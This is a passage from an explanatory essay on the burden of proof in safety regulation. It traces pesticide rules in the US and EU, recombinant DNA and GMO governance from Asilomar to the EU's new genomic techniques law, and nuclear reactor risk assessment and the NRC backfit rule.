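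The burden of proof explains only part of the difference. Pesticides kill living things by design, and farmers spray them on food, so EPA would probably have examined them more closely under any law. There were also only hundreds of active ingredients in pesticides, compared with tens of thousands of industrial chemicals. A patented pesticide can earn enough to pay for years of animal tests, whereas many industrial chemicals sell in small amounts or at low margins. The "least burdensome" clause was a separate obstacle for EPA, since Congress could have required the agency to prove a risk without requiring it to compare every possible remedy.

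The pesticide figures are also poor in absolute terms. Twenty years after Congress put the burden on makers, nine in ten of the sampled pesticides and ingredients lacked the data for a full assessment. The 1988 deadlines then led makers to supply much of the data that the burden alone had not produced. Makers of new pesticides lose something if they fail to supply evidence, but makers of old ones did not, and a burden of persuasion seems to produce evidence mainly when there is such a loss.

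### Europe

The European Union has tried to impose that kind of loss on makers of existing chemicals too. Its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, follows the rule "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with safety data, and larger volumes require more tests. Companies had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register existing chemicals, depending mostly on volume. By the last deadline they had registered more than 21,000 substances.

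REACH shifts the burden of production much more than the burden of persuasion. Once a file is complete, the company can sell the chemical without waiting for anyone to judge it safe. Authorities that want to restrict it must still show an unacceptable risk. A company needs permission only for a short list of especially dangerous substances, and can get it by showing either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. Even complete files can lack important safety information. When the European Chemicals Agency examined 286 files in 2018, choosing many because it suspected gaps, it found such information missing from about three-quarters.

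European pesticide law is stricter. From 1993 the EU reviewed about 1,000 active substances that were already on the market, and only about 250 passed. Some 70 failed on safety, but two-thirds of the total dropped out because companies never submitted a complete file or withdrew their submission. As in the American review after 1988, most of the products that disappeared left the market without a ruling on their safety. Some may have been dangerous, and others may have sold too little to justify the cost of testing.

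A 2009 EU regulation added rules based on hazard, meaning the harm a substance can cause, rather than risk, which also depends on how much of it people are exposed to. For example, the EU will not normally approve a pesticide classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen unless exposure is negligible, even if its maker shows that the benefits are large. Nathan Donley, a scientist at an American environmental group, calculated in 2019 that pesticides banned in the EU made up more than a quarter, by weight, of those American farmers used in 2016. Makers carry the burden of proof in both the EU and the United States, so much of that gap must come from differences in what they have to prove, along with differences in crops, pests and politics.

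European approvals also expire, generally after 10 to 15 years, and the manufacturer must then make its case again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed ending these expiry dates for most substances as part of Omnibus X, a package of changes to food and feed law. Thin (2026), in *X Marks The Spot*, a newsletter critical of the plan, warns that pesticides could stay on sale indefinitely without anyone checking them against new science. The Commission argues that regulators could concentrate on the riskiest substances, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026). The whole package would save public authorities an estimated €661 million a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements*.

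The proposal would not change the maker's burden of proof for a first approval. Today an approval ends unless the maker applies to renew it, whereas an unlimited approval would continue until an authority decided to reopen the case. The present system is less strict than it sounds, because the Commission extends approvals when a review runs late through no fault of the maker. Supporters can fairly say that a deadline authorities routinely miss protects nobody. But in an open letter described in Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026), 573 researchers and other experts replied that the EU's food safety authority had said it could clear its backlog much faster with a modest increase in resources.

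National governments agreed on a narrower version in September 2026. They would give unlimited approvals only to low-risk substances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). Most others would get approvals of 15 years at first and 25 years on renewal. The campaign group foodwatch says in *EU opens the door to forever pesticides* that the draft before the European Parliament would instead extend unlimited approvals to around 200 substances now waiting for renewal. Governments had hoped for a deal by the end of 2026, but the Parliament has put off its vote until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026).

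## 1974 to 2026: genetic engineering, from a halt by scientists to two opposed regimes

Legislators decided what drug companies, reactor operators and pesticide makers had to prove, but in genetic engineering scientists imposed the first restrictions on themselves, before any law covered the work and before anyone had been harmed. In the early 1970s they had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. They usually put this DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. This worried some of them, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

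In a July 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. The first would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

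The pause was to last until somebody had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition mattered more, because it let research resume without proof that the molecules were harmless.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause. Most were scientists who were doing recombinant DNA research or had relevant expertise, and 21 were journalists, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. A large majority agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk.

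*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the conference statement by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. The statement also recommended biological barriers, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and required researchers to test these bacteria rigorously before relying on them. The organisers considered some experiments too dangerous to do even with these precautions, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They admitted that their estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted precautions to be strictest at the start.

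The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with a scale for how weak the host organism was. The middle grade on that scale required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to maintain the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. The guidelines barred six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of an engineered organism.

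The guidelines for recombinant DNA research (NIH 1976) applied only to NIH laboratories and to researchers with NIH money, who could lose their funding if they broke the rules. Companies could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, but none passed.

### Why the rules relaxed

Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infectious disease, who knew how hard it would be to turn the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, into an epidemic pathogen. Specialists reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and lost much of its ability to live in people. When volunteers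 swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had also bred a much weaker version that burst unless researchers fed it a chemical it could not get in the gut.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tried to measure the danger directly. They inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours, into K-12, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some of the engineered DNA caused infections when the researchers injected it in other forms, though far less efficiently than the virus. Opponents of the research had sued in 1977 to stop the study. Stopping it would have prolonged the ignorance that justified the restrictions. A federal judge refused to block the study in March 1978.

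New guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, two months before Rowe and Martin's team published its main results. The guidelines exempted many experiments and reduced containment for others. A year later, NIH allowed most work with E. coli K-12 at the lowest level of physical containment.

The evidence about K-12 was strong, but researchers could infer little from it about other hosts. The polyoma experiment was a severe test, but it covered only one virus in one kind of animal. Supporters of relaxation also pointed out that nobody had fallen ill, but this was their weakest argument. By the rule of three, even 1,000 laboratory-years without an accident would be consistent with a rate as high as three per 1,000. Many laboratories had also worked under strict containment, so their record could not show what would happen without it. Nobody was systematically monitoring the workers, and a cancer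 might have taken decades to appear.

The decision has held up well. Researchers have since cloned enormous numbers of genes, and this routine work has caused no known outbreak. Later disputes have been about experiments on pathogens that were already dangerous. Nobody could have known this in 1979, but the NIH reduced the risk by relaxing the rules in stages, which it could have reversed.

### Three agencies, three burdens

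The ban on releasing engineered organisms became a problem once researchers wanted to test them outdoors. In 1983 the NIH approved a field trial by Steven Lindow of the University of California, Berkeley, who had removed a gene that lets a common bacterium promote frost on leaves. A court blocked the trial in 1984 because the NIH had not adequately assessed its environmental effects, and nobody sprayed such bacteria on a field until 1987.

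In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws and so created three different burdens of proof. Its premise was that genetic engineering is not dangerous in itself, so regulators should look at the product.

| Agency | What it examines | Who must show what | If the agency does nothing |
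|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Harm to other plants | The developer must show that the crop poses no plant pest risk | The crop stays under restrictions |
| EPA | Insecticides that a plant makes itself | The maker must show that the risks are reasonable | The crop stays off the market |
| FDA | Safety of the food | The FDA must usually show that the food is unsafe | The food can go on sale |

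StarLink maize shows the difference between the EPA's approach and the FDA's. The plant made a protein that killed insects. In 1998 the EPA allowed the maize only as animal feed because its developer could not rule out that the protein caused allergies. Two years later campaigners found traces of the maize in taco shells, and food companies had to recall hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein was responsible.

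The USDA's rules date from 1987. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) describes them as based on a presumption of plant pest risk "until proven otherwise". Developers initially needed a permit for field trials. Since 1993 they have been able to use a simpler notification procedure for many crops, or to petition the department to lift its controls. In such a petition, "the burden rests with the developer", according to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026).

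But the presumption depends on how the developer made the plant. It covered most early crops because engineers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes plant tumours. A developer who used no plant pests could avoid the rules. In 2011 the USDA told the lawn-care company Scotts that the department had no authority over its herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, because Scotts had inserted the genes with a gene gun and taken none of them from a plant pest. Bluegrass spreads easily, so it was arguably a better candidate for review than many of the crops the department regulated.

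### The FDA's presumption of safety

Under a 1958 law, a company that adds a substance to food must get the FDA's approval first, unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe. In May 1992 the FDA announced that it would presume that this exception covered genes added to plants, and most of the proteins they produce, as long as these resembled substances already common in food. It reasoned that people eat DNA in nearly every meal and that plant breeders had long introduced new genes without review. Companies could consult the agency before selling a new variety but did not have to.

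Developers have generally consulted the FDA anyway, partly because food processors and foreign buyers expect them to. When a consultation ends, the FDA writes that it has no further questions and leaves it to the company to conclude that the food is safe. In 2001 the agency proposed requiring companies to notify it 120 days before selling a new engineered food, but it never issued a final rule.

The main legal challenge was *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000). The plaintiffs, who included scientists and religious leaders, cited memos in which some FDA staff had warned that genetic engineering might produce unexpected toxins. They argued that experts could not generally recognise these foods as safe if the FDA's own staff disagreed. The court sided with the FDA, holding that the policy did not require formal rulemaking because it was only a presumption, which evidence about a particular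 food could rebut. It found that the 1992 record gave the FDA a rational basis for the presumption, and declined to consider later statements by outside experts. It also held that consumers' wish to know how a food was made was not enough on its own to require a label.

The court deferred to the FDA's presumption that engineered foods were generally recognized as safe, but did not itself find that they were safe. The FDA had adopted this presumption before anyone had sold an engineered crop. By contrast, the Supreme Court had refused in 1973 to accept that a drug was generally recognized as effective without controlled studies. The best justification for the FDA's presumption is probably that most of the new substances were proteins, which people normally digest, and that a company remained liable if it was wrong about a food's safety.

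### Substantial equivalence

Toxicologists normally test a chemical by giving animals far more of it than any person would consume. This does not work well for whole foods, because a rat that eats little except potatoes will be malnourished however the potatoes were bred. In 1993 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed comparing each engineered food with its conventional counterpart. If the two are "substantially equivalent", regulators can concentrate on the differences.

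Monsanto's first herbicide-tolerant soybean shows how this works. The company added a bacterial gene for an enzyme that keeps working when a farmer sprays the plant with the weedkiller glyphosate. Monsanto's researchers published the main studies in 1996.

1. **Choose a comparator.** They used the soybean variety from which they had made the new one, and grew the two under the same conditions.
2. **Compare the composition.** They measured protein, fat, fibre, amino acids and fatty acids, as well as natural substances that can be harmful, such as lectins and trypsin inhibitors. They concluded that the beans were equivalent apart from the new enzyme.
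3. **Test the known difference.** The enzyme broke down quickly in simulated stomach fluid. Mice showed no ill effects after a single dose more than 1,000 times what people were likely to eat, relative to body weight.
4. **Feed the whole food to animals.** Rats, chickens, catfish and dairy cows ate the new soybeans for between four and ten weeks and did as well as animals on ordinary ones.

The method can catch real problems. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to improve them as animal feed. When researchers tested the beans against blood serum from nine people with Brazil nut allergy, serum from eight reacted, and Pioneer dropped the product. But the researchers knew where to look because the gene came from a food that already caused allergies, and a protein new to the human diet is harder to judge.

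Erik Millstone, a British specialist in science policy, and two colleagues attacked the concept in *Nature* in 1999. They called it pseudo-scientific because nobody had said how different a food must be before it stopped being equivalent. They also argued that it served as an excuse not to require toxicological tests, and pointed out that Monsanto had measured the composition of soybeans grown without glyphosate, although farmers would buy the seed so they could spray the crop with it. Monsanto's researchers later analysed sprayed beans and again found them equivalent. The OECD's defenders replied that the comparison was only the first step in an assessment, and international food standards adopted in 2003 describe it that way.

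There was also a statistical problem. Companies usually looked for a significant difference between the two crops and treated the absence of one as reassuring, so a small, noisy study was more likely to produce a reassuring result. Suppose that a nutrient in ordinary maize varies by up to 10% from the comparator, and that the engineered maize appears to contain 6% more. With a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the true difference could be anywhere from −4% to +16%, which is not statistically significant, so the maize passes. A larger study with a margin of 3 points would put the difference between 3% and 9%, which is statistically significant even though it is well within the normal range.

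In 2010 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) told companies to run a second test that starts from the opposite assumption, that the crops differ by more than the normal range. The large study passes this test, but the small one fails because it cannot rule out a difference of +16%. The change put the burden of persuasion on the company in the statistics as well as in law, and gave it a reason to run a better study.

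### Europe requires permission

A 1990 European Community law barred anyone from releasing or selling a genetically modified organism (GMO) without consent. The law applied whenever genetic engineering was used, whatever the product. Companies submitted a risk assessment to one national authority, and the other governments could object.

By the late 1990s the European public had lost much of its trust in official assurances about food, especially after the British government admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. The European authorities approved no new GMOs between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced they would try to block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law authorised this halt, but it worked because premarket approval lets an authority keep a product off the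 market by not deciding.

In February 2000, during the halt, the European Commission published a *Communication on the precautionary principle*. The Commission defended precaution but also tried to set limits on it. It said authorities should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and any measures should be proportionate, consistent with measures on similar risks, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to revision as evidence comes in. For products that did not already need approval, the Commission rejected a general reversal of the burden of proof, but said authorities could place the burden on the producer case by case.

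The EU then strengthened the law. A 2001 directive limited approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor approved crops. A 2003 regulation on food and feed bars authorisation unless the applicant has "adequately and sufficiently demonstrated" that the product has no adverse effects on health or the environment. EFSA reviews the evidence, the Commission proposes a decision and national governments vote. They have rarely reached the required majority for or against, so the Commission usually decides.

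Since 2004 the Commission has authorised dozens of engineered crops for import, mostly as feed for European livestock. But farmers in the EU grow only one, an insect-resistant maize first approved in 1998. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing any risk, and more than half of them quickly opted out. A company can therefore meet the burden of proof on safety and still be unable to sell seed there.

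### The trade dispute

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. WTO rules let countries protect health and the environment, but the measures must rest on a risk assessment. If there is too little scientific evidence for an assessment, a country may act provisionally while it seeks more evidence.

The panel found in its September 2006 report that the EU had imposed a general halt between June 1999 and August 2003, which had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It found such delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also ruled against six countries, including France and Germany, that had banned crops the EU had already approved. Those countries could not claim that the evidence was insufficient, because the EU's own scientific committees had made assessments using it and had found no new reason for concern.

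The panel stated that it was not deciding whether engineered crops were safe or "like" conventional ones. It did not question the EU's right to require approval before sale, and it declined to settle whether the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law. The EU could therefore keep the burden of proof on companies, as long as it judged their evidence within a reasonable time.

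### What the studies found

Most of the research on food safety has been reassuring. In 2010 the Commission summarised 130 EU-funded projects, carried out over 25 years by more than 500 research groups, and concluded that genetic engineering is not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. In 2012 Chelsea Snell of the University of Nottingham and colleagues reviewed 12 long-term feeding studies, lasting up to two years, and 12 studies over several generations of animals. They found no sign of a health hazard, though they criticised the design of some of the studies.

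The best-known contrary result is a 2012 study by the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini, which reported more tumours and earlier deaths in rats that ate herbicide-tolerant maize for two years. Each group had only ten rats of each sex, and many rats of that strain develop tumours in old age whatever they eat. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 as inconclusive, and another journal republished it. The EU then funded a two-year study of the same maize, which used 50 rats of each sex per group in its cancer test and found no harmful effect. The EU study is much better evidence, but a test with groups of that size could still miss a small increase in risk.

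In the broadest review, published in 2016, a U.S. National Academies committee found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. The committee also compared trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with trends in Western Europe, where they had eaten far fewer. It found no differences that suggested the crops caused harm. Such a comparison could reveal only a large effect. Better studies of people are hard to do, partly because engineered foods sold in the U.S. were not labeled as such for two decades and few people know how much of these foods they have eaten.

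The committee did find that weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate where farmers relied on it too heavily, which was a serious agricultural problem. Neither the FDA's comparison of foods nor the USDA's test for plant pests addressed this. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that the USDA had to release a herbicide-tolerant alfalfa from its controls once the agency found that the plant was not a pest, whatever other harm the crop might do. The developer had met its burden of proof, but on a narrower question than the one many farmers cared about.

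### Gene-edited plants

Newer tools such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding genes from another species. The resulting plant may be impossible to tell from one that arose by chance. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations since well before genetic engineering, and hardly any country requires a safety review of plants made this way.

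In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants were GMOs under the 2001 directive, so breeders had to prove they were safe. Plants from older mutation methods, such as radiation, were grandfathered because of those methods' long safety record, even though gene editing is more precise.

The USDA went the other way in 2020, when it exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced and let developers decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. It reasoned that conventional breeding had not led to concerns about plant pests. In December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck the rule down. The court noted that a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study had called the assumption that all conventionally bred crops have acceptable risks "not scientifically justified", and that the USDA had not acknowledged this.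 Conventional breeding has produced at least one toxic potato, the Lenape, which growers had to give up in 1970. The department had also said for more than a decade that it ought to consider whether engineered plants might become weeds, then dropped the idea without addressing its earlier reasons.

The judge did not find that the exempt plants were dangerous. He upheld the USDA's decision not to require field-test data from developers, even though the 2002 study supported requiring it, because the USDA had acknowledged the disagreement and relied on 30 years of its own reviews. The clean record helped the USDA only where the agency explained how it had used that record. At least 99 plants had already gained exemptions, and the ruling applied only from its date, to avoid disrupting existing products.

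The older rules therefore came back, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) resumed taking petitions on 3 March 2025, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, a notice from its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). In May 2026 USDA asked the public whether it should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all, and wrote that decades of reviews had not revealed materially different risks. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that USDA expected to publish an interim rule that year. In November USDA was still handling crops under the old procedure, including a new petition for corn, according to *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026).

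England left the EU's system with a 2023 Act on "precision-bred" organisms, meaning those whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding or natural processes. The rules for plants took effect in November 2025. Developers need official confirmation that a plant qualifies and separate authorisation to sell it as food. The Food Standards Agency carries out a full assessment only if the changes raise questions about matters such as toxicity, allergy or nutrition. For many plants, developers therefore have to prove similarity to conventional plants rather than prove safety directly.

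The EU has now adopted a comparable approach, which Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the most radical change to EU GMO rules in three decades. The new regulation covers plants with targeted mutations or with genes from species that could crossbreed with them. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also produce. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants, according to the European Commission. The rest fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GMO label.

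At the Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides cannot be in category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable*. This exclusion makes more sense as a response to harm from how farmers use such crops, which the American system missed. It is hard to justify by the number of genetic changes, since a single mutation can make a plant tolerate a herbicide. Governments can still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers cannot use either category, according to *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* by ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology.

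The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Before then, the Commission must decide what information developers have to supply. In December 2026, a gene-edited plant in the EU therefore still needs full authorisation as a GMO, even if a breeder could have produced the same plant with radiation and sold it without that authorisation.

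## 1975 to 2026: reactor safety by calculation, and the burden on new requirements

In 1974 a company could still get a reactor licence without saying how likely a serious accident was, and nobody had a credible way to calculate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just replaced the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), published the first full attempt at such a calculation in October 1975. The estimate soon lost official support, but the method now affects what applicants must show and when the NRC can order changes at a licensed plant.

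### How the calculation works

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into steps whose failure rates engineers can measure or estimate, and then combines them. An NRC training course, *Tutorial on Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, demonstrates it with a worker who wants to know how often she will oversleep and be late. An event tree follows her 250 working days a year through everything that could get her up:

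| Alarm | Worker | Backup | Result | Days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings (97%) | Gets up (90%) | Not needed | On time | 218 |
| Rings (97%) | Sleeps on (10%) | Someone wakes her (90%) | On time | 22 |
| Rings (97%) | Sleeps on (10%) | Nobody wakes her (10%) | Late | 2.4 |
| Fails (3%) | Sleeps on | Someone wakes her (20%) | On time | 1.5 |
| Fails (3%) | Sleeps on | Nobody wakes her (80%) | Late | 6 |

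Each figure in the last column is 250 multiplied by the probabilities in its row, so she is late about 8.4 days a year. The 3% comes from a fault tree, which sets out the ways one part of the system can fail. She sets the alarm wrong on 1.6% of days, the house has no power on 1.2%, and the clock breaks on 0.01%.

If she bought a second clock and the two failed independently, both would be silent on about 0.1% of days, and she would be late fewer than three days a year. But a power cut stops both clocks, so she would still be late about five days. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the main reason calculated risks can be far too low. Wellock reports that around 1970 General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion. Outside experts thought the odds were between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and a manufacturing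 defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives a later example. The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of them at once. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing exactly 12 that year would be about one in 100 billion.

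### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had begun its study in 1972, hoping that low probabilities would offset the alarming death tolls in WASH-740. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people, who spent three years and $4 million on it. They analysed two plants in detail and applied the results to the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. American reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years. None had melted down, but by the rule of three, this record excluded only meltdown rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year.

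The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was 50 times the one in a million that AEC experts had long assumed. The study found that most melts would do little harm outside the plant. The worst case it reported would kill 3,300 people soon after the accident, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

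The Reactor Safety Study's most useful finding was that most of the risk came from small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures, rather than from the large pipe break that had dominated licensing. To meet their burden of proof, applicants had mostly been addressing an accident that accounted for a minority of the risk.

The summary, which most readers saw, compared reactors favourably with plane crashes, earthquakes and meteorites. It put the uncertainty in the probabilities at only a factor of five either way. After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the panel praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It found the error ranges "greatly understated", because the data were thin, the study team could not properly quantify common-cause failures and some of the statistics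 were questionable. It also called the summary a poor description of the report. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the results were too optimistic by at most a factor of four and were probably pessimistic.

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but they could still use the method to compare designs or accident sequences. This distinction was sensible because many errors affect both sides of a comparison.

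Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump failure raised the pressure, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. Cooling water escaped while the control panel suggested that the valve was shut. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed. The building held, and little radiation got out. In *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history, Bartel (2016) notes that the study had warned of small leaks but had not foreseen this sequence or analysed this reactor design. The accident therefore supported the study's ranking of dangers more than its numerical estimates.

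### Checking the estimate against the record

Raju counts eight commercial reactors whose fuel had at least partly melted by the end of 2012, in 15,247 reactor-years of operation worldwide. They include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima. Worldwide operation has since passed 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. No more cores have melted, so the rate is now about one per 2,500 reactor-years.

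At one in 20,000, there should have been about one melt, and the chance of eight or more would be about one in 100,000. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, one in 4,000, there should have been five, which is close to the actual number. The central estimate therefore looks too low for the world's reactors overall.

Even so, the core-melt estimate may not have been too low for the plants Rasmussen's team studied. Chernobyl and the two French reactors on Raju's list had very different designs from those plants. The three Fukushima melts had one cause, and counting them as one accident reduces the total to six. The total also depends on which reactors and accidents are included. Raju leaves out experimental reactors, such as the breeder on Lake Erie, while the World Nuclear Association lists only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents. The United States has had one commercial core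 melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with any rate between about one melt per 1,000 reactor-years and one per 100,000.

After Fukushima, critics of the NRC emphasized the gap between calculated and observed rates. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought the comparison was oversimplified. He had a point, since a worldwide average is weak evidence about a particular plant.

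Manufacturers' figures for newer designs are harder to defend. Westinghouse calculated a core-damage rate of about one in two million per year for its AP1000 reactor. Operators would need about six million reactor-years without an accident to confirm that. Raju concludes that the historical record rules out such figures, even if safety has improved steadily. That conclusion seems too strong for designs that had barely operated, but the record gives a reason for doubt, because analysts tend to go wrong by leaving out causes of accidents, and they can do that for a better design too.

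### A number for "safe enough"

In 1986 the NRC published safety goals that expressed acceptable risk in numbers for the first time. Under the goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar limit of 0.1% applied to cancer deaths.

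Nobody can observe risks that small, so the NRC also uses targets for calculated accident rates. Raju gives these as one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in a million for a large release of radioactivity. WASH-1400's estimate would meet the first target, but the worldwide accident record would not.

The goals are aims rather than licence conditions, and they did not quantify the "adequate protection" that applicants must provide. Probabilities have still become important evidence, and since 1998 companies have been able to use them to justify loosening requirements at their plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC made owners calculate these probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the calculations ignored the spent fuel stored at each site. The NRC issued guidance on the technical quality of the calculations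 in 2004.

### The backfit rule

A backfit is a change that the NRC imposes on a plant after licensing it. The agency ordered many in the 1970s, and companies complained about having to redo finished work. Under a rule it adopted in 1985, the NRC must first show that a backfit would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public and that this increase justifies the cost (eCFR, the online code of federal regulations). The burden of persuasion therefore shifts from the applicant to the NRC for most improvements after licensing.

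The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rule in court, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost in deciding what adequate protection requires, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 and explicitly exempted changes from cost justification if they are necessary for adequate protection, bring a plant into line with existing requirements, or redefine what counts as adequate.

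An example with invented numbers shows what the burden involves. A $15 million change would halve a plant's core-melt rate, from one in 20,000 a year to one in 40,000. The plant has 20 years left, and a melt would cost $10 billion. The expected saving, ignoring interest, is

(1/20,000 − 1/40,000) × 20 × $10 billion = $5 million,

so the NRC could not order the change. If the starting rate were one in 2,500, like the worldwide record, halving it would save $40 million and the change would easily pass. An optimistic risk assessment therefore protects the company from new requirements, and the company usually produces the assessment.

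WASH-1400 identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. The rule required plants to show that they could cope for a limited period, typically four or eight hours, which was much shorter than the days-long outage at Fukushima.

In March 2012 the NRC issued three orders in response. They required portable equipment at every plant to keep the fuel cool without the normal power supply, reliable vents at 31 reactors with containments like Fukushima's, and better water gauges in every spent fuel pool. The commissioners declared the first two necessary for adequate protection and exempted the third from the backfit rule, so they did not have to prove that any of the three was worth its cost.

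Later proposals did face that test. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended adding filters to the vents, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release steam during a meltdown. The filters would cost roughly $15 million per reactor, more than the benefits the staff could put a dollar value on. The staff argued that the uncertainty about severe accidents justified the filters anyway. The commissioners disagreed and dropped the idea in 2015, although several European countries already used such filters. In 2019 they voted three to two against a general requirement to protect plants from recalculated flood and earthquake hazards, and left the matter to case-by-case decisions under the backfit rule.

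The outcome in these cases depended mostly on whether the commissioners described a measure as necessary for adequate protection. Since "adequate protection" has no fixed meaning, they could avoid the burden when they were convinced of a danger and rely on it when they were not.

### The British approach

In Britain a reactor operator has to justify not making a safety improvement. Parliament introduced reactor licensing in 1959, after a fire at the Windscale plutonium reactor in 1957. Each operator now writes its own safety case, which inspectors challenge, instead of following detailed rules. It must keep the case up to date and review it fully about every ten years. Safety cases spread to other industries, notably offshore oil after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

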